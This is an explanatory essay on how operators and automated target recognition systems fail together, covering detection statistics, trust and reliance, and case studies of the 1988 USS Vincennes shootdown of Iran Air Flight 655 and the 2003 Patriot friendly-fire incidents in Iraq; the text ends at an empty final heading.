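# When automated target recognition fails because of how operators and algorithms work together

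## Target recognition as a joint task of operator and algorithm

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects, classifies or identifies targets in sensor data such as radar, infrared or video. Armed forces want it because their sensors collect far more data than analysts can review. In most systems the software marks or suggests targets and a person decides what to do with the result, which engineers call aided target recognition (AiTR). *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the first chapter of a textbook on the subject, treats most ATR systems as aided in this broad sense.

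Some misidentifications start with the software, such as when it labels a bus as a missile launcher. Others happen even though the software's output was right, because the operator misread it, disbelieved it or expected something else. Some software errors do harm only because the display hid them or the operator had stopped checking. Rules that require human judgment over the use of force are based on the assumption that a person will catch at least some of these errors.

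### From sensor to decision

When a drone points its infrared camera at a road with several vehicles on it, the software first has to find them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) surveys recognition in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes. It divides the work into detection, which locates regions that may hold a target, and classification, which assigns each object to a category. Infrared systems commonly work the same way. Much of the difficulty comes from clutter, which is anything that resembles a target but isn't one, such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees.

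The category may be coarse ("vehicle") or fine (a particular model of tank), but even a fine category does not identify whose tank it is. Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral, which usually requires information from outside the image. An identification friend or foe (IFF) device can supply some of it by sending a coded query and reading the reply of a friendly or civil transponder. The rest comes from contextual cues, which are information outside the target's own signature, such as an intelligence warning or recent fighting nearby.

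The software then reports the object's position, its category and the estimated probability that the category is correct, called the confidence score. A score of 0.9 should mean that nine in ten objects with that score belong to the category, but this holds only if developers have checked the scores under conditions like the current ones. The operator may not see the score, because the mission and the available bandwidth limit how much of the report reaches them.

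The operator often sees the algorithm's output as a box or circle over the video. In the U.S. Army's August 2025 article *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, a squad leader who had tried target recognition software on small drones said it circled people and tracked them as they moved. The operator looks at the marked object and accepts the label, rejects it or asks for another look.

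The operator usually sees different evidence from the algorithm and judges it with the algorithm's answer already in view. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of software that receives 14-bit images at 120 frames per second, while the person watches 8-bit video at 30 frames per second with annotations on top. The operator has also normally seen the box drawn by the software before judging what is inside it. This check can be very short. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began with AI for drone footage and grew into a targeting system. One officer in the book describes approving its detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to Manson's figures in GZERO Media (2026), the system could process around 1,000 targets a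 day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to verify or cross-check has been eroding.

### Counting errors

A hit is a report of a target that is present, and a false alarm is a report of a target when there is none. The numbers of hits and false alarms depend on both sensitivity and the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ in psychology, is how well a person, an aid or a team distinguishes targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they report a target. The response criterion is how much evidence it takes for them to report one. The table below uses invented counts for four aids, each tested on 100 scenes with a target and 100 without.

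| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling criterion | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 1.7 |
| Strict criterion | 60 | 40 | 8 | 92 | 1.7 |
| Lax criterion | 92 | 8 | 40 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Higher sensitivity | 92 | 8 | 8 | 92 | 2.8 |

The aids with a d′ of 1.7 are equally good at telling targets from clutter. They differ only in where the designer set the threshold, which trades misses against false alarms. An aid can reduce both at once, as in the bottom row, only with better data or better use of the data it has. The same distinction applies to operators. An operator who expects an attack may report targets on weaker evidence without being any better or worse at telling them from clutter.

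Real targets are often rare, which makes the threshold matter more than it appears to from the table. If the aid with the middle criterion examines 1,000 objects, 10 of them targets, it will find 8 targets and raise 198 false alarms, so about one alert in 26 will be genuine. In their 1997 article, a standard reference on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common reason why operators neglect an aid. They added that designers often ignore how rare the condition to be detected is when they set the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

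### The four outcomes and the fixed-output test

Once a person makes the final decision, the accuracy of the software and the accuracy of the outcome come apart.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm right** | The operator accepts a correct output | The operator rejects, misreads or overrides a correct output |
| **Algorithm wrong** | The operator catches the error | The error goes through |

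A test of the software alone shows how many cases fall in each row. It cannot show how they divide between the columns.

An interaction failure is a wrong joint decision that would have been right if the display, the context or the level of trust had been different and the algorithm's output had stayed the same. When an operator rejects a correct output, the decision usually fits this definition. When an operator accepts an error, it fits only if the operator could have seen the error, because no display would have helped if the image was too poor for anyone to tell.

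Researchers can run this test directly by giving the same labels to different groups of people on different displays. After an incident, investigators can't replay the decision and have to argue from logs, testimony and similar cases, so a finding of interaction failure is a weaker claim. Such a finding also doesn't rule out the software as a second cause, since a better classifier might have prevented the same mistake.

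It also helps to know what the person thought before seeing the output. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, traces each decision from the person's first guess, through the choice of whether to switch to an AI answer, to the result. This distinguishes people who gave up a correct answer from people who never had one, which the four cells don't show.

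Interaction failures arise by three routes, which often overlap:

- Misleading context: an operator who has a warning of an enemy column takes a correctly labelled civilian lorry for a troop carrier.
- Badly calibrated trust: an officer who has approved hundreds of sound detections approves a wrong one without looking.
- Presentation: soldiers who opened a suggested target in a virtual prototype of ATLAS, a US Army targeting aid, easily lost track of where they had been scanning, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*.

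Only the ATLAS example comes from a real trial. The soldiers reported a risk that ground they meant to search could go unsearched, rather than a wrong identification. The developers responded by changing the display so that the view returned to its earlier position after each check, which did not require changing the detections.

### A failure of the technology alone

For contrast, in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested a neural network that sorts radar images into 40 models of civilian vehicle, with no operator involved. The network was trained on images from sandstone and bare soil scenes. It correctly identified 96.8% of the images held back from those scenes, but only 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The ground was part of the cause. A network trained on images with the vehicle blanked out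 still named the right model 75.6% of the time in the familiar scenes and 6.9% of the time in the new ones. Showing only a square around the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so most of the loss has some other source. Because there was no operator, there was no display, context or trust to change.

Project Maven met the same problem in the field. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms good enough for desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow. Detection scores there dropped to between 10% and 30%, and began to recover after vendors retrained the algorithms on new images. These failures involved earlier versions of the algorithms, but Shaya's results show that the weakness persists. When an operator is present, it also matters whether anything on the screen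 indicated that the software was working in unfamiliar conditions.

### Trust and reliance

Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, define trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do its task. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. The situation matters because confidence based on how well Maven's algorithms worked over desert would have been far too high over snow.

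Misuse is relying on an aid when one's own judgment would do better, and disuse is ignoring an aid when relying on it would do better. Both terms compare what the operator did with what would have worked, and neither implies a motive. Kraus recounts that, in Maven's early deployment in Somalia, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. This was disuse only if the software would have improved on their own judgment. More than half of its detections were wrong at that stage, but later, during a raid, the algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Without counts of what the operators found unaided, it is unclear whether disconnecting the software was disuse.

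Automation bias and algorithm aversion, by contrast, explain behaviour. Automation bias is using an automated output instead of looking at and weighing the evidence. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, use the term more loosely, for a tendency to favour information from automated systems over other information. Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is known to be good.

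Either can cause the corresponding error of reliance, but there are other causes. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) includes among them failing to notice that there is a choice between the aid and one's own judgment, and misjudging how useful each would be. An operator may weigh all the evidence carefully but overestimate the software and accept a wrong label, which is misuse without automation bias. A log that records only the click on "accept" doesn't show whether the misuse came from automation bias or from such a misjudgment. The difference matters because better information about the software's reliability would help the careful operator but may do little for one who is not looking at the evidence.

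### Does a better algorithm make a better team?

Much of the enthusiasm for ATR comes from the expectation that a more accurate algorithm makes a more accurate team. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quote General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, who could not imagine such a system failing to identify vehicle types better than a gunner working from memory. In his account, the gunner would then check the system's answer and pull the trigger. A member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but she reports in The Wire China that the team had trouble testing this, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy.

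The expectation is reasonable as far as it goes. Let *a* be the share of cases the algorithm gets right, *p* the chance of a right final decision when the algorithm is right, and *q* the chance when it is wrong. The team's accuracy is then

*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

If *p* is larger than *q* and neither changes, raising *a* always makes the team more accurate. But operators adjust to the aid they have. Suppose *a* is 80%, *p* is 95%, and operators catch 60% of the algorithm's errors (*q*). The team is then right 88% of the time. If the algorithm improves to 90% and *p* stays the same, but operators relax and catch only 10% of its errors, the team's accuracy falls to 86.5%.

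Jatho and Kroll consider a hypothetical system that is 98% accurate and a trained operator who is 88% accurate, and ask whether the operator will question the system under fire. If the task is a yes-or-no choice and the operator and system err independently, they disagree in about 13.5% of cases, and the system is right in 87% of those. Overruling the system is therefore usually a mistake, but it is the operator's only way to catch the system's errors, so the operator has to judge which disagreements justify it.

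Even if an operator's trust in the algorithm stays constant, she may also count the same evidence twice. For example, she may see a gun barrel and then treat a label that the software derived from the same barrel as separate evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who makes this error. In this theoretical model, a more capable AI can make her less accurate when its evidence overlaps heavily with her own. In the data that Kong and colleagues analysed, from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions, AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. However, the participants gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the stronger of the two AI models would have done better alone.

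Experiments on the broader question of whether a better algorithm makes a better team have had mixed results. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a user study in which an improved model lowered the team's performance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. The overall effect disappeared when the analysis covered only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The meta-analysis is also less direct evidence against the common expectation than the user study, because a team that falls short of its best member may still gain from a better algorithm. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly, against about three quarters for the best AI on each team, chosen with hindsight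 for every question. That result may not carry over to target recognition, where operators can have only seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

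## USS Vincennes, 1988: accurate data and a wrong identification

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. According to the ship's own recordings, the aircraft was climbing inside a civil airway at an airliner's speed.

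The recordings came from Aegis, the combat system that linked the ship's radar, weapons and displays. Aegis tracked aircraft automatically, but the crew had to identify them, so it was not ATR in the full sense. But the recordings let investigators compare the computer's data with what the crew believed, almost second by second. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists of the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US inquiry, and his superiors' comments.

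### The last seven minutes

Flight 655 took off at 06:47 UTC, 27 minutes late, and Aegis detected it almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away. Its transponder replied to IFF queries with the code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. Only military aircraft use Mode II. In the table, the middle column comes from the ship's data tapes and the right-hand column mostly from testimony.

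| Time (UTC) | Recorded by Aegis | Said at the time or recalled later |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, Mode III only | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer tells the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 is approaching |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | One operator recalls reporting a descent |
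| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | The air-warfare officer hears repeated reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots |

The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key at 06:54, and the first missile hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. He had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds when he decided to fire. The first report of falling altitude that Fogarty accepted came 20 to 30 seconds before that decision.

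The testimony is less reliable than the tapes. Several operators remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced one of these memories to the aircraft's altitude as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile struck. The operators who radioed warnings to the aircraft gave altitudes of 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet, which matched the tapes, shortly before others in the same control room reported a falling altitude.

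The incorrect account of the flight also reached Washington. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts that description with Fogarty's findings.

### Why the crew expected a fighter

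*Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of them had fired on the cruiser's helicopter at about 06:15, and at 06:43 the cruiser and the frigate USS *Montgomery* opened fire. At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the cruiser's guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on target, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room. Rogers kept his display on the boats because he considered them the more immediate threat, and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. The fight also made it plausible that an aircraft heading for the ship was joining in, since Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a clash with US forces in April.

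Intelligence warnings also made a hostile aircraft seem more likely. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and US commanders had told their ships to expect Iranian retaliation for Iraqi attacks over the 4 July weekend. In the month before the incident, US ships in the area issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. That record would lead an officer to expect a challenged aircraft to be military, but it omits the airliners that nobody challenged, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

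Bandar Abbas served both military and civil aircraft, so a take-off from there was weak evidence of either. Ten civil departures were due that Sunday. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable when the track appeared, but Flight 655 was running late. Rogers also noted that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline of the airway, whereas airliners he had seen before had kept to it. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the air-warfare officer's screen showed it as a single line.

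The transponder report turned suspicion into an identification. At 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply was probably genuine but came from another aircraft. The supervisor was using a separate IFF control unit, which accepted replies only from a set distance. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the distance setting did not move with it, so the unit was still picking up replies from around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply.

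General George Crist, head of US Central Command, considered this explanation plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source. Aegis never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655. The tactical information coordinator, who reported on tracks to the senior officers, queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply, but the aircraft remained labeled as an F-14.

The aircraft's silence then seemed to confirm the label. Some of the warnings on the military distress frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", so an airliner's pilot would not think they were for him. Those on the civil distress frequency addressed an unidentified aircraft. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor that frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. He recommended that future warnings include the aircraft's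 transponder code, which Aegis had recorded correctly throughout. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, investigated separately and found that the flight crew were properly qualified, with no sign that they were unfit to fly. Its conclusions are reprinted in *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989).

### How the data reached the captain

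Each console had a small text display that listed a track's number, course, speed and altitude. The altitude was correct, but to tell whether it was rising or falling, an operator had to compare it with an earlier figure from memory. The four large screens used by the captain and his senior officers could not show altitude in real time. They could show labels typed by the crew, and at 06:50 an operator tagged the track as an F-14. Everyone could now see the mistaken label, but the evidence against it was on the small displays.

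The direction of travel mattered because the altitude alone was ambiguous. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports that crews generally consider aircraft above 20,000 feet no threat and aircraft below 10,000 feet more of a threat, and that those in between are hard to classify. Flight 655 was between those altitudes for most of its last two minutes.

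The airliner's track number also changed from 4474, which *Vincennes* first reported to other ships, to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. At 06:52 an operator selected 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the tapes recorded about 380. The similar speeds suggest that someone may have confused the two aircraft, although there is no evidence that the operator passed on the figures. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks in the data link between ships, but people could still have confused them in conversation.

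During the final minute, Rogers depended almost entirely on what people told him. The internal voice circuit was overloaded, and the tactical information coordinator used every free moment on it to report the approaching aircraft, eventually shouting. The air-warfare officer told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending rapidly, without checking the character display in front of him. The officer testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Rogers did not usually read his own display either, because he thought the operators were better trained to do it. Another officer, who had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

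The commanders disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone, and Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that even a climbing aircraft was low enough to attack the ship. On this view, the crew's response criterion was already so low that they would treat an aircraft flying towards the ship from Iran as hostile unless they had evidence that it was not.

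If Crowe was right, a better altitude display would have corrected the identification without necessarily preventing the attack. The outcome would still count as an interaction failure, because the same data in a calmer setting would probably have led to a different decision. USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, provides only a partial comparison, because it was outside the gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. Officers on *Sides* heard *Vincennes* report an F-14, but two of the crew judged the aircraft to be a pilgrim flight and the captain decided it was not a threat. He cited its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience.

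### Scenario fulfilment and the rival explanations

The testimony and the tapes differed so much that Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for advice. They proposed scenario fulfilment, in which a person already convinced of what is happening rejects data that do not fit and perceives data that do. On this account, the Mode II report convinced the tactical information coordinator that he was watching an F-14, and he perceived a descent because he expected an attacking fighter to descend.

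Scenario fulfilment explains why the errors ran in one direction, with the reported altitude too low and the reported speed too high for an airliner climbing out. It fits the timing less well, because the coordinator had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since about 06:50, yet Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until about 06:53.

In the same US Department of Defense report, Fogarty suggested a simpler possibility. From about 15 miles, the coordinator began calling out the aircraft's range whenever the circuit was free. Range was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude, or the coordinator may have swapped the two figures on his display. His recollection is consistent with a swap, because he remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, while the tapes recorded almost 13,000 feet. Such a mistake would explain when the reports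 went wrong, though the crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 may still explain why nobody questioned them.

Fogarty also thought that stress may have played a major part. The crew had never been in combat, and they were handling a gunfight, a jammed gun and a possible air attack at the same time. But stress does not explain why they mistook the airliner for a descending fighter in particular, and crews make similar mistakes outside combat. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes later Navy simulations in which experienced teams confused track numbers and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. Time pressure and ambiguous data made such biases worse, so combat may have aggravated existing weaknesses.

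Some evidence also supports an explanation based on command climate and organisation. Rogers had rearranged the control room for the Gulf. His most experienced air-warfare officer now sat beside him, handling radio reports on the fight at sea as well as the air picture, and a less experienced officer took over the post normally responsible for double-checking the data. The coordinator thought this officer weak and began to take the lead himself. A 1992 thesis listed by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, also proposes organisational and contextual factors as an alternative to stress. There is weaker evidence that Rogers was simply too ready to fire, at least in the air engagement. He had said he would engage the aircraft at 20 miles, but he let it pass that mark even though his air-warfare officer had asked to fire there.

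There is a strong case that interface design was a cause, because specific features of the displays match specific errors. The IFF unit did not follow the selected aircraft, and the main screens omitted the altitude. Fogarty recommended changing both, and Crowe suggested showing directly whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Still, the correct altitude was available on the consoles throughout. Crist thought the air-warfare officer should have checked it, and he issued the officer a letter of censure. The Secretary of Defense ordered the letter withdrawn on the recommendation of Crowe, who argued that officers in combat have to rely on their subordinates and cannot check every figure. If so, the remedy has to include a display that senior officers can read at a glance.

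### Did Aegis identify the aircraft as civilian?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a paper mainly about an experiment with West Point cadets, uses the case to illustrate the harm that algorithm aversion can do. According to the paper, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected this output.

The official investigation does not support this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was left to human judgment. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III code also could not establish that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft used Mode III and sometimes flew along civil air routes. An operator entered the first designation, "unknown, assumed enemy", as the track crossed the coast,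 and the F-14 tag also came from the crew.

Aegis recorded a flight that fitted an airliner's profile, and someone who combined the altitude, route and code could have identified it correctly. But the crew had to make that inference themselves, because Aegis gave them no civilian label to reject. There is also no sign that they distrusted the machine. The air-warfare officer trusted his colleagues so much that he did not look at his display.

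The crew never received a correct identification, so a navy trying to prevent a similar error should give crews clearer displays and train them to check spoken reports against those displays. Training the crew to trust the system more might have helped if they had rejected a correct identification.

### The Navy's redesigned displays

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Hutchins and colleagues explain that the programme was also meant to address the opposite error. In 1987 the captain of USS *Stark* had judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held his fire, and its attack killed members of his crew. Making captains slower to shoot would have reduced one risk but increased the other, so the researchers wanted to help crews tell threats from harmless aircraft.

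Their prototype, described by Morrison and colleagues, mostly rearranged data that ships already had and left the decision to the officers. An arrow beside each track showed whether its altitude was rising, steady or falling. A side-on plot showed the aircraft's altitude and distance over time, and the ranges of its weapons and the ship's. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, and the assumptions behind it. For example, an officer who treated an aircraft as a threat might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon.

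The researchers tested an earlier, similar version with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team played two scenarios with the new displays and two without. All the scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time. With the displays, teams identified more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks, but not at the late one. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they exchanged less basic sensor data by voice. A smaller share of their clarifying messages were questions about speed or altitude. The captains and their deputies gave the displays an average usefulness rating of 5.97 out of 7.

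These results support the idea that presentation was part of the problem, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of any one display. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues did not report how often teams actually made such attacks. Without that count, it is impossible to tell whether defence was more timely because teams were better at distinguishing threats from other aircraft or merely because they were more ready to act.

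## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: friendly aircraft classed as missiles

US Army crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq accepted a computer's wrong classification, whereas the crew of USS *Vincennes* had misread accurate data. The Army crews' Patriot air-defence system reported incoming missiles and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

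### How automatic mode became the default

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, argues that Safeguard's logic did not suit Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where there are more objects to confuse with one another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles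 because these engagements were too fast for people to control every step. In Hawley's view, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it continued to rely on automatic mode.

In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days.

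Friendly flights therefore outnumbered real targets by more than 4,000 to one. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a false-alarm rate of only about one in 20,000, but those two were also 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, as Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The system's own false-alarm rate was probably higher, since these figures leave out aircraft that it misclassified without firing.

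### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings. As the pilot began his descent, the Patriot computer classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The classification criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough to include a descending fighter. The Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

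The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had checked its transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches during the flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

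The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if the power failure had stopped the transponder from transmitting at all.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The track met all the criteria and their rules of engagement allowed self-defence, so they launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

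The crew had little else to check the symbol against. Their communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link of their own to the wider air picture.

An early press report, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), suggested that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft. The Board found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, and instead criticised the planners for not taking the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

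### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Fox News reported. According to Government Executive, the radar had mistakenly identified the F-16 as hostile, and the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover.

The pilot also made an identification error, as the Defense Science Board reported that he believed the battery was an enemy one. The battery may still have been a real threat to him, since a Patriot had shot down the Tornado the day before. Other coalition pilots had already had to manoeuvre hard and call controllers to make Patriot radars break their lock, according to the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

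### The F/A-18

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* from near Karbala in central Iraq. There are two accounts of how Patriot shot one of them down. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also classed it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front detected the aircraft, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

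In Hawley's account, nobody ordered a launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave them a second look at each track. When the missile report came in, the officer directing the battle from battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

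Hawley also describes a different technical fault. He attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar, and says nothing was flying where the track appeared. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile and found the F/A-18.

The accounts of the order may be compatible, because an order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. Hawley, whose team had read the official inquiries, explains how a launch could happen without anyone intending it. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. Neither account mentions the aircraft's IFF or gives the amount of time available.

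The inquiries also differed over discipline. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*) but decided against disciplinary action.

### Technology, interaction and organisation

The table separates the main causes of the two shootdowns. It follows Hawley on the false track and the effect of the order.

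| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | Overly broad missile criteria; a transponder fault that gave no warning | A false missile track caused by radar interference |
| **Interaction** | A missile symbol that the crew had learned to trust; training to fire early | Automatic mode, which turned an order to prepare into a launch; reports that reinforced one another |
| **Organisation** | No data link; missing Mode 1 codes; air routes that ignored the batteries' positions | A standby rule added while automatic mode stayed on |

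The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displayed the computer's classifications as icons on a screen. Such an icon shows an object's category but not how narrowly the object met the criteria for that category.

It also doesn't show which evidence the computer has already used, so an operator could easily count the Tornado's missing IFF reply twice, once as part of the missile symbol and again on its own. The operators in the F/A-18 case faced a similar problem. Two Patriot batteries agreed, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because two systems of the same type are likely to make the same mistakes.

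### Could the crews have caught the errors?

In the Tornado case, the result of the fixed-output test depends mainly on the Patriot crew's isolation. The British Board thought a fuller air picture would probably have improved the crew's chances of recognising a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. A better screen alone might not have been enough, because the battery had no data link to supply the missing information.

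The Board also judged that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing. This supports the case for a different firing procedure, although the algorithm would have corrected the error rather than a person. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real missile could have destroyed the radar or killed the crew.

On balance, the Tornado shootdown was probably an interaction failure, if the Board was right about what the crew would have done.

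If Hawley is right, the choice of mode made a clearer difference for the F/A-18. In semi-automatic mode, the same false track and the same order would not have launched a missile, though the officer might not have rejected the track even then. The Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort the Patriot missile after launch, but Hawley regards this as hindsight bias. If Central Command's account is right, a pause before launch might have achieved little, because operators at three sites already believed the track was a missile.

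The Patriot crew had left the console to take cover, with the system still in automatic mode, when the radar locked on to the F-16. No display could have helped, because nobody was there to see it. Someone would have had to stay at the console, or the crew would have had to switch off automatic mode before leaving.

### Was the equipment mainly at fault?

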